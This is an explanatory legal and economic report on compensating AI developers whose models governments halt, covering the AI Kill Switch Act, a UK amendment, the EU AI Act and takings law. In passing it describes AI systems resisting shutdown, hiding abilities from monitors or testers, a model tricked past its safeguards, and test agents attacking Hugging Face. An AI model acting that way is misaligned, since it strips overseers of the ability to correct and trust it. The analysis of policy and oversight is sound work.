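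| Handgun owner | Criminals | Yes, in general terms | Many owners, but dealers most heavily |
| Halted AI developer | The developer, often together with misusers | Usually the general risk | Mostly one company |

Legislators have been more willing to pay people who bought a dangerous product than the company that made it. Congress kept indemnities for farmers when it ended automatic payment to pesticide manufacturers, and it reimbursed rural carriers but not Huawei. An AI law that followed this pattern would pay a customer like Legion before it paid Anthropic, although the developer would have the better claim under the takings clause. A customer's best hope of government compensation is therefore a statute, and a developer that wants such a statute may have to accept that its customers will be paid first.

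## What do AI laws and bills say about paying halted developers?

Neither the main US bill on shutting down AI models nor the EU AI Act provides for paying a developer that obeys an order to stop. One British proposal mentions compensation, but its wording would probably deny payment to a developer that complied. Halted developers would therefore have to rely on their constitutional or Convention rights, and the details of each text could strengthen or weaken those claims.

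### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill went to committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill covers AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering the system earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

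The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include cases where a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities from monitoring, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour its developer didn't intend. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

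*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's text fits neither event well. In June, researchers got Fable 5 to do what they asked, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The government could argue that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic hadn't intended, but on that reading almost any successful trick against a model's safeguards would justify a shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test and ran on experimental models, which may have earned OpenAI nothing. The Secretary could widen some of the bill's definitions by rule, but as drafted, officials who wanted to halt a model over a disputed flaw might still have to use export law.

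The bill also wouldn't cover a precautionary ban on training, because the Secretary can act only after an incident. The measures the bill lists all concern models that are already running, although the list isn't exhaustive.

### Deadlines and penalties

A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill sets no limit on how long an order can last.

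After notice and a hearing, a developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The hypothetical developer under Order A, the 90-day suspension, loses about $6.7 million a day in net earnings, so the maximum penalty is about three times what it would save by disobeying.

| Time since the order | What happens | Earnings lost by obeying | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
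| 2 days | Last chance to ask for reconsideration | $13 million | $40 million |
| 7 days | Latest date for the Secretary's answer | $47 million | $140 million |
| 60 days | Last chance to go to the D.C. Circuit | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| 90 days | Order A ends | $600 million | $1.8 billion |

A developer would almost certainly obey the halt and contest it later. Even if it petitioned at the last moment and won, it would have lost about $47 million by the time the Secretary answered, and the bill gives it no way to recover that money.

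### What silence about compensation means

The bill doesn't mention compensation, but under *Monsanto* that omission wouldn't remove a developer's right to sue for a taking under the Tucker Act. The D.C. Circuit's power to review an order probably wouldn't displace the claim either, since the bill doesn't let that court award money. The developer would still have to prove a taking.

Other parts of the bill would mostly help the government defend against such a claim. The developer keeps its weights, so it couldn't argue that officials had destroyed or seized them. The government could also cite an incident that had already happened, which would support a nuisance or necessity defence much better than a disputed flaw would. Developers that trained models after the bill became law would know that a shutdown was possible.

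A developer would have the strongest case for compensation if the incident were minor and the halt long. Suppose a model ignored an instruction at a power company, did no damage, and was fixed within a week. The bill requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If the Secretary kept the model offline for two years anyway, the emergency would no longer explain most of the developer's loss.

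The bill would make it easier to show that a halt was authorised, because it gives the Secretary an express power that the Commerce Department arguably lacked in June. But the bill also explicitly requires that an incident has occurred, so halting a model without one could defeat a compensation claim. Under *Darby*, the case about the eviction ban, a good-faith mistake about whether something counted as an incident probably wouldn't defeat the claim.

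Unlike the Defense Production Act, the bill also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over contracts they break by obeying an order. A developer that shut down a model would depend on the terms of its customer contracts for protection.

### New clause 12 in Britain

In June 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by eleven other MPs from several parties, proposed adding shutdown powers to a British cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. A minister could use these powers if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, creating a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within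 seven days.

The clause would also let the High Court order compensation, but not for use of the shutdown power. The regulations would require data centres to prepare for a shutdown, for instance by installing equipment and holding regular exercises, and failing to do so would be an offence. If officials reasonably believed that somebody had committed this offence or was about to, they could close premises or turn systems off. Only the target of that enforcement action could apply to the High Court under the clause.

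Strangely, the clause would let a company ask for compensation if officials suspected it of failing to prepare, but would give no right to compensation to a company that had prepared properly and shut down when the minister told it to. The drafters may have intended the remedy as a safeguard against mistaken enforcement, which would make sense, but they left out the company that did nothing wrong and bears a loss for the public's benefit. That company could still challenge the minister's direction in the ordinary way, and claim damages under the Human Rights Act if the direction breached the Convention.

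The clause sets no criteria for whether the court should award compensation, or how much. If Order B, the permanent withdrawal, came before the High Court, the judge could award the developer its $7 billion loss, the $2 billion it spent on the model, or nothing. Judges would probably look to the Convention's fair balance test for guidance.

Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 has a more precise compensation rule. An inspector can close a food business at once if it poses an imminent risk to health. The inspector's authority must then compensate the owner for losses from complying, unless it applies to a court within three days and the court agrees that the risk existed when the inspector acted. An arbitrator settles disputes over the amount. A similar rule for AI would compensate developers that officials halted by mistake, but not those whose models were dangerous.

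### The clause in the House of Lords

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated Sobel's clause with many other amendments on June 16. The Commons didn't add the clause to the bill. UK Parliament's list of the bill's versions, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), shows that the bill reached the Lords on June 17.

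Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version there. The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) keeps the words "ordering compensation" and extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. This would help a developer that rents its computing, because Sobel's version placed duties only on data centre operators and left unclear whether a developer could apply to the court.

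However, Lord Clement-Jones added a subsection on criminal penalties to the new version without updating the numbered references that followed. Read literally, the compensation remedy now depends on a right to apply to the court that the cited subsection doesn't contain. British judges can correct obvious drafting errors, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), so the mistake probably wouldn't defeat a claim. But relying on a court to correct it would be risky for a claim worth billions.

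Lord Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In September, the Cabinet Office responded that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", since people could still develop or misuse the same models elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the proposal was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

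If a British minister halted a model after all, its developer could quote the Cabinet Office's view that blocking access achieves little to argue that the order failed the fair balance test. The minister could reply that even a partial safeguard is worthwhile during an attack on British hospitals or power stations.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed another amendment, which would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, suspend systems that failed its safety standards. An amendment from Baroness Kidron would require the institute's approval before anyone could offer certain AI products in Britain. Neither amendment provides for compensation, and a developer refused approval under the Kidron amendment would probably have no possession to rely on under the Convention.

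### Orders to a developer's customers

The British government's amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order organisations that provide essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products if those products posed a risk to national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. Ministers would have to consult it first where practicable, unless national security required otherwise, and any order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The amendments don't provide compensation for the supplier or its customers.

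If ministers told banks, hospitals and energy companies to stop using a model, its developer could lose much of its British business without receiving an order itself. A US court would probably compare the developer to the steel buyer in *Omnia*. The developer would do somewhat better under the Convention, which can protect an established clientele. But such an order would closely resemble Britain's removal of Huawei equipment, where the government gave operators time to remove it but no money.

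Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On October 19, the government tabled a further amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), says a government clause tabled at about the same time would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for companies that refuse. Inspection and testing wouldn't halt a model by themselves, but they could lead to a dispute over property if officials demanded trade secrets and failed to keep them confidential.

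### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is already law and grants the broadest powers of the three. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

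Under the Act this is a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A court would therefore probably treat it as a binding order. The Commission must consider the measure "necessary and appropriate", but the Act requires no specific level of danger for a withdrawal. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead, much as the US government accepted Anthropic's commitments in June.

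National authorities have similar powers over AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. Under Article 79, they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and poses a risk, and the company has at most 15 working days to do so. Unless the matter is urgent, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the decision, compared with Anthropic's 90 minutes.

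The Act doesn't provide for compensation, even if the Commission later finds that a national authority's order was unjustified. The authority must then withdraw the order, and the company could sue the member state for its lost income under the rule in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996) if the breach of EU law was sufficiently serious. By contrast, EU product law explicitly allows member states to let their authorities charge companies for the cost of investigating products that broke the rules.

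A developer seeking damages from the Commission would face a similar test. In *Bergaderm* (2000), a French company had gone into liquidation after the Commission restricted a possibly cancer-causing ingredient in its sun oil. The Court of Justice refused compensation because the company hadn't shown a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protected it. The Commission had acted on disputed scientific evidence, as it might if experts disagreed about a flaw in an AI model.

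A developer that had followed every rule might have the best claim to compensation. Article 82 lets national authorities act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. Its provider would have to remove the risk by a deadline, and might have to take the product off the market. The provider could argue, as the salmon fisherman did in *Mott*, that one business shouldn't bear the whole cost of protecting the public. The government would answer that companies could tell from the Act that compliance might not be enough.

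## Should an AI law pay developers it halts, and on what terms?

None of the AI laws and bills discussed so far gives a developer that obeys a halt order a clear right to payment, so anyone drafting the next one has to decide whether to include one. Lawyers and economists have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, mostly over land. But a landowner can do little to stop the government from wanting a site for an airport, while a developer's safety work affects whether officials need to halt its model. This difference weakens the case for paying every halted developer but leaves a good case for paying some.

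### Fairness and demoralisation

In *Armstrong*, the case about liens on unfinished boats, the Supreme Court said that the takings clause stops the government from making a few people carry "public burdens which, in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public". If officials suspend the hypothetical model for 90 days over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, its owner loses $600 million, which would be less than $2 each if divided among all Americans.

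Governments often impose unequal losses without paying for them. A tariff cut can ruin one factory and help the one next door. Brian Lee (2019), in *Uncompensated Takings*, accepts that equal treatment alone can't explain why the owner of condemned land deserves payment when the factory owner doesn't. He argues instead that a community that takes land for a fire station must itself pay, because it gains by means of the owner's loss. Similarly, a customer who takes a carton of milk from a shop without paying has acted wrongly even if a bystander pays the shopkeeper. Lee doesn't think a community owes money for every loss that a change in the law causes.

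This reasoning clearly applies to a government that takes a developer's weights for its own use. It applies less well to a justified withdrawal, because the public gains only freedom from a danger that the developer created. Richard Epstein, a law professor who favours much broader compensation than courts award, draws a similar line, according to *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011), a survey of the economics. He argues that the government acts for its citizens, so it owes nothing for stopping a nuisance, which they could have stopped themselves without paying. Fairness is therefore a good reason to pay the owner of a safe model but not the owner of a dangerous one. It is less clear whether fairness supports paying the owner of a model that is dangerous only because foreign spies might misuse it.

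In 1967 the law professor Frank Michelman proposed a more practical test. It compares the cost of running a compensation scheme with "demoralisation costs", the losses that arise when owners and their sympathisers realise that the owners won't be compensated. The government should pay under this test if, for example, valuing the loss from a mistaken suspension would cost $20 million in expert and legal fees, but refusing to pay would lead other developers to abandon useful work worth $500 million.

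Lee objects that Michelman's test measures people's reactions rather than justice. A government could pass the test by keeping its uncompensated orders secret. In *Transition Policy* (2003), the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow makes another objection, that appeals to owners' expectations are circular because owners expect payment only where payment is the custom. If a law announced that the government would withdraw dangerous models without paying, developers would have less reason to feel cheated. But no law had announced this before the June letter to Anthropic, so the argument from demoralisation is stronger for abrupt orders like that one.

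### Investment

Developers that fear an unpaid halt will invest less in AI. Kaplow argues that less investment is sometimes desirable. He compares legal change to flooding. If the government covers flood losses, people build too much beside rivers, because they keep the profits without bearing the losses. Likewise, a manufacturer that expects no payment for a banned product will make less of anything that might prove dangerous. Kaplow accepts that his argument depends on officials banning the right products. If they often halt safe models, the fear of a halt will discourage work that society wants.

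Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) argued that markets should handle the risk of policy change as they handle other risks. Kaplow (1992), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, added that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance is imperfect, but his model assumed that owners could buy some insurance. Shavell (2013), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, notes that earlier writers on takings and legal change found no insurance against these risks. Masur and Nash (2010) concluded that insurers couldn't price such insurance, so any relief would have to come from the government.

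Large developers can also spread the loss across many shareholders. Order B, the permanent withdrawal, costs the hypothetical developer 14% of its worth. A pension fund with 1% of its money in the company would lose 0.14% of its savings. The founders of a start-up with one product can't spread their loss this way, so the argument from investment is stronger for small developers than for large ones.

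### Would paying make officials more careful?

Officials who can halt a model without paying compensation may do so too readily. Economists call this fiscal illusion, meaning that a government ignores costs that don't appear in its budget. Kades (1994) argues that governments need a special incentive to act well because only they know which property they might take. With AI, the developer often has the information advantage, since it usually knows far more about its model than officials do.

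Kaplow replies that the budget doesn't record the benefits of government action either. Suppose officials estimate a 10% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage. Withdrawing it would cost $7 billion and prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, so they should do it. But an agency that had to pay the $7 billion and received none of the $10 billion benefit might leave the model on sale.

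Kaplow also doubts that officials overlook losses like these. A company about to lose billions will lobby hard, while millions of people who each face a small risk may not organise at all. Compensation could even lead to more halts, because developers would object less if the government paid them. However, the little evidence he cites suggests that a duty to pay reduces how much governments do. A 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states that had to pay less compensation.

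Requiring an agency to compensate the developers it halts might lead to fewer orders without leading to better ones. Serkin (2006) proposed reducing the compensation local governments owe because he thought they were so averse to financial risk. *Insuring Takings Claims* warns that local governments may fail to enforce their rules when owners threaten to sue, because they generally can't insure against such claims. A small AI safety agency would be in a similar position if it had to pay from its own budget. With a budget of $100 million a year, it would need 70 years to pay for Order B.

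The US government pays court awards from a permanent fund, so a successful takings claim would do little to deter the agency that ordered the halt. Heller and Krier argue in *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings* that there can be good reasons to make a government pay without compensating every owner, and sometimes to do the reverse. An AI statute could charge the agency a modest sum for each mistaken halt, enough to matter in its budget, and pay the developer from central funds.

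### Paying rich companies

Taxpayers may object to compensating some of the most valuable companies in the world. Asia Times reports that share listings could value Anthropic and OpenAI at over $1 trillion. If a withdrawal cost a $1 trillion company 14% of its value, full compensation would be $140 billion. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* already objects to the public support that AI companies receive through tax credits and government investment.

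The institute defines a bailout as support that keeps a company or industry from collapsing. Payment for a mistaken halt compensates a company for a loss the government caused by mistake, so it isn't a bailout in this sense, even if the company is wealthy. Payment for a justified halt is much closer to a bailout.

Supporters of regulation might still want to compensate developers to weaken the industry's opposition. *Pluralism and Regulatory Failure*, which models competing interests in land regulation, concludes that compensation makes sense only when one side has more political influence than the other. Environmentalists with little influence should favour it, because landowners who are compensated resist less. People worried about AI could reason the same way. Kaplow warns that payment can buy off opposition to bad rules as well as good ones, and that companies lobby harder for favours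 if they expect to be compensated for losing them.

### What full payment does to precautions

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Lee illustrates it with an owner who can spend $4,000 on an improvement worth $5,000, on land that the government has a 50% chance of taking for an airport. On average the improvement will be worth only $2,500, so building it wastes $1,500. The owner wouldn't build if she expected no compensation, but she would if she expected full compensation, because she would receive $5,000 either way.

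Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that paying no compensation is efficient when owners can't influence whether the government takes their land. Full compensation is inefficient because it grows with every dollar the owner invests. Miceli and Segerson explain that a fixed payment would be as efficient as paying nothing.

Blume and his colleagues found that when owners can influence the government's decision, as AI developers can, neither full payment nor zero payment is efficient in general. Suppose that precautions such as longer testing and a better filter would cost the hypothetical developer $300 million and reduce the chance of Order B from 20% to 10%. Order B would cost it $7 billion, so the precautions would reduce its expected loss from $1.4 billion to $700 million. The developer would take them if it expected no compensation, but not if it expected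 full compensation, because the government would then cover the loss either way.

If the government pays a share *c* of the loss, the precautions save the developer $700 million × (1 − *c*). This exceeds $300 million only if *c* is below four-sevenths, or about 57%.

| Share of the loss paid | Expected loss without precautions | Expected loss with precautions | Saving | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
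| 0% | $1.4 billion | $700 million | $700 million | Yes |
| 29% | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| 57% | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | Makes no difference |
| 80% | $280 million | $140 million | $140 million | No |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The switching point depends on the cost of the precautions and the developer's other reasons to be careful. If the precautions cost $600 million, the developer would stop taking them once compensation passed 14%. If, at their original cost, they also saved it $200 million in expected lawsuits, it would take them until compensation reached about 86%.

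Some writers think the problem is exaggerated. Lee argues that the waste is probably negligible for land, and Miceli (2007) found in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that the compensation rule needn't affect how much landowners invest. Their arguments are less reassuring about AI, because a careless developer may endanger other people, not just waste an investment. For the same reason, withholding compensation isn't enough to make a developer careful. If the precautions also prevented $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders, they would be worth up to $1.7 billion, but the developer would still spend no more than $700 million to avoid a halt. Legislators would need safety rules or liability to get the developer to spend more.

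Paying too little can also distort a developer's choices. In Miceli and Segerson's model, an owner who expects too little compensation overinvests to make the land too valuable for the government to take. A developer might similarly rush its model into hospitals and power companies so that officials would hesitate to switch it off.

### A reason to hide bad news

A developer that fears being halted without compensation has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about problems it finds. Suppose an internal test suggests that a model hides its abilities from testers. If the developer reports the result, there is a 50% chance of Order B. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that officials will find out and withdraw the model anyway. Without compensation, the developer's expected loss is $3.5 billion if it reports the result and $700 million if it doesn't.

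The fine for not reporting would have to be $28 billion to close that gap, more than half of what the company is worth. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, a fine of about $4.7 billion would be enough. The government could also pay developers that report. If the chance of discovery stayed at 10%, the government would have to cover 80% of a reporting developer's loss for reporting to cost no more than silence.

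But 80% is well above the 57% at which the developer stops taking precautions. Compensation high enough to make it report a danger would therefore also lead it to skip the precautions, unless the law paid only developers that had taken them.

Wildlife law offers some evidence that owners behave this way. The US Endangered Species Act can stop landowners from logging old pines where red-cockaded woodpeckers live, usually without compensation. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, found that North Carolina forest owners were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, when the trees were near the birds, which kept the trees from growing old enough to attract woodpeckers. Adler, in *Money or Nothing*, argues more generally that restrictions without compensation discourage landowners from conserving habitat voluntarily. The nearest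 equivalent in AI may be a developer that avoids a test because it fears the result.

A legal duty to report helps only if it covers the relevant warning sign. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on how regulators interpret a single definition, and calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A promise of compensation could be one such incentive.

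### Eight possible designs

**Paying nothing** is the cheapest rule and the simplest to administer, and it keeps developers careful. But it gives them the worst incentive to report, and it leaves developers halted by mistake with nothing. Governments often soften an unpaid ban by delaying it, as Britain did with Huawei equipment. Kaplow considers delay worse than compensation when a product is harmful, because the harm continues in the meantime. A government that wants to be kind to the developer of a dangerous model would do better to pay than to leave the model on sale for six more months.

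The UK's Civil Contingencies Act leaves compensation to ministers. Kaplow dislikes case-by-case relief because it encourages lobbying and leaves owners unsure what they will receive. A developer can't rely on a payment that a future minister may refuse, so the chance of one would do little to encourage reporting.

**A court decides.** A judge is harder to lobby than a minister. But Britain's new clause 12 lacked criteria for when to pay and how much. Without them, a court's decision would be as hard to predict as a minister's and would take longer.

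**Costs only.** The government could repay the $2 billion that the hypothetical developer spent on its model. That is 29% of the Order B loss, low enough to keep the precautions worthwhile. Calculating costs takes less guesswork than forecasting lost profits, but developers could collect more by inflating their expenses. The formula also needs a cap at the model's market value, or the government might pay $2 billion for a model that nobody wanted to buy.

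Miceli and Segerson describe rules that pay only owners who invested efficiently. An AI statute could similarly pay only developers that ran specified tests, reported the results and obeyed the order to halt. Developers would then have a reason to take precautions even if compensation were full, because those that skipped them would receive nothing. However, officials would have to specify in advance what a careful developer does, and the right precautions change every few months.

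**Payment for mistakes.** Miceli and Segerson proposed a rule under which the government pays in full if its order did more harm than good, and nothing otherwise. This gives officials a reason to avoid bad orders, while developers expect no payment for good ones. In the precautions example, a developer paid only for mistaken halts would still save $700 million by taking the precautions, as long as they prevented only justified halts.

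Kaplow objects that anyone who can identify a bad policy should correct it rather than pay compensation for it. But a suspension may prove mistaken only after the developer has lost the money.

The statute would have to define what counts as a mistaken halt. Suppose officials saw a 30% chance that a model would cause $10 billion of damage, suspended it at a cost of $600 million, and then found that it was safe. The order was reasonable when they made it, but wrong in hindsight. If the aim is to discipline officials, the law should judge the order by what they knew at the time. If the aim is to be fair to the developer, hindsight is the better test, and compensation should come from central funds so that officials aren't penalized for a sensible decision. Either test requires the law to say clearly what justifies a halt. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*,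 warns that current proposals for AI kill switches leave this dangerously unclear.

**An industry fund.** Developers could pay into a fund that compensates any of them that officials halt, which would answer the objection to using taxpayers' money. If everyone paid the same, careful developers would subsidise careless ones. If contributions matched each developer's risk, full cover against Order B would cost $1.4 billion without the precautions and $700 million with them, so the developer would again have reason to spend the $300 million they require. The fund's managers would face the pricing problem that Masur and Nash think defeats private insurers, though the managers could demand to see developers' safety tests.

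A statute could make a developer immune from lawsuits over contracts it broke by obeying a halt order. If customers would otherwise have claimed $200 million after a suspension, the developer would save that amount at no cost to the public, but its customers would bear the loss. The developer would still not recover its own lost income.

### Musser's claims mechanism

In his June 2026 article on AI regulation and takings, Musser recommends that AI laws give companies a way to claim compensation without first suing in federal court. He calls this perhaps the most important of his four proposals. He is writing about laws that force developers to disclose trade secrets, not about halt orders.

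Musser thinks Massachusetts lost its whole disclosure law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* because the law gave the tobacco companies no way to obtain compensation. He contrasts that law with the arbitration system for pesticide data that the Supreme Court approved in *Monsanto*. He argues that if an AI statute included a similar procedure, a court would be unlikely to strike down the entire statute, and a judge would be less likely to second-guess the arbitrator's figure.

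The first advantage would be smaller for a federal halt order, because the Tucker Act already lets developers claim compensation afterwards. It could matter more for a state order, since developers may find it harder to sue a state for money. The second advantage applies to both. Arbitrators with experience of AI companies could value a suspended model faster than a court. They could also do it in private, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal its finances and methods to competitors.

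Arbitrators can decide how much to pay more easily than whether to pay. The pesticide arbitrators valued data that a competitor had already used, but after a halt order, the developer and the government would first argue about whether the model was dangerous. A statute could leave that question to a court and send only the valuation to arbitrators. Musser's mechanism would therefore supplement a rule about who qualifies for payment, not replace it.

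### Three test cases

This example assumes that the model subject to Order A, the 90-day suspension, turns out to have been safe, and that the model subject to Order B was dangerous. Of the $600 million loss under Order A, $150 million is spending on idle chips and staff.

The third case is an industry-wide pause on training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing all the leading American developers to reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose five developers each spend $1 billion on idle chips and staff during the pause.

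| Design | Mistaken suspension | Justified withdrawal | Training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ministers decide | Unpredictable | Probably nothing | Depends on lobbying |
| A court decides | Probably something, after a long wait | Probably little | Probably nothing |
| Costs only | $150 million | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Complied and reported | $600 million if the developer qualifies | $7 billion if it qualifies | Up to $5 billion |
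| Payment for mistakes | $600 million | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Industry fund | $600 million | Depends on the cover | The fund may run out |
| Immunity | No cash, but fewer claims | No cash, but fewer claims | Little effect |

The case for payment is strongest when a suspension was a mistake. The developer did nothing wrong, the public benefited from the check, and paying does little to encourage carelessness. A rule that pays for mistaken suspensions suits this case best, and it could reasonably require the developer to have answered officials' questions honestly, since a developer that hid its test results may have caused the mistake.

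In the justified withdrawal, full payment would give $7 billion to a company that built something dangerous. Paying nothing is easier to defend, but it gives the next developer a reason to stay silent about a danger it finds. A compromise is to pay half to a developer that took the required precautions and reported the danger itself. Under the assumptions above, half is below the 57% limit, so the precautions would be worthwhile even if officials couldn't check them. Reporting would cost the developer an expected $1.75 billion. If inspectors had a 30% chance of discovering the danger, silence would cost an expected $2.1 billion, so the developer would report even without a fine. The numbers won't be this convenient for real developers, but the example suggests that moderate payment and good inspections work better together than either does alone.

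The case for cash compensation is weakest for the pause. Every developer stops, so none loses ground to the others, and each can sell its existing models for longer before something better replaces them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called this kind of mutual benefit an "average reciprocity of advantage", and Miceli and Segerson explain that judges have used the idea to refuse compensation for restrictions that apply to all landowners alike. An industry fund would be of little use, because all its contributors would claim at once. Paying developers if the pause proved mistaken would hardly work either, because if no disaster followed, it would be hard to tell whether the pause had been unnecessary or had succeeded. Developers would probably gain more from early notice of the pause and a fixed end date, which would let them rent out their chips during it.

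### What a statute can't take away

Legislatures can always pay more than a constitution requires. Lee notes that fair market value is the minimum for a taking in the United States, and that Congress and the states often pay more. A statute could also provide compensation where the Constitution requires none. Courts make the government pay for property it confiscates in an emergency but not for property it destroys, a principle that Lee, in *Emergency Takings* (2015), calls startling. Congress could promise to pay for safe weights that officials deleted in a crisis, even if the necessity defence would defeat a constitutional claim.

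When a halt is a taking, Congress can't pay less than the takings clause requires. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county had charged a man about $23,000 for road improvements before it would let him put a home on his land. The Supreme Court held that the clause limits such conditions even when a legislature imposes them. In an article also titled *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, Hodges and La Fetra (2025), who argue for property owners, read the decision alongside earlier cases such as *Knick* and *Horne* to mean that legislatures must obey the clause too.

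A clause that refused payment, limited it to costs or reserved it for developers that reported would therefore be valid only for halts that aren't takings. The same is true of a clause that paid only for mistaken halts, because a justified seizure can still be a taking. If officials seized the only copy of weights worth $10 billion and the statute capped payment at $2 billion, the developer could sue for the other $8 billion. Congress could require developers to take their claims to arbitration or an industry fund first, as long as they could still sue for any shortfall.

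Congress might try to avoid paying the minimum compensation by making developers waive it in return for a licence. Musser describes a similar dispute over trade secrets. Some scholars think the government can freely use a company's secrets if it never promised to keep them confidential, while others say that making a company give up its property in exchange for a licence is an unconstitutional condition. A waiver that covered only the withdrawal of dangerous models would be easier to defend than one that also let the government seize the weights without paying.

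European legislatures have more freedom, because the Convention often lets a state halt a model without paying, though it doesn't normally let the state take the weights without compensation. A European law that otherwise denied compensation would be safer if it let a court award some to a developer that had borne an excessive burden.

Giving a halted developer immunity from customers' claims costs the government nothing, but in Europe a state can violate the Convention by cancelling existing claims, as Belgium did with the shipowners' claims over accidents. An immunity clause should therefore apply only to claims that arise after the law takes effect, so that customers can negotiate prices and refund terms with the risk in mind.
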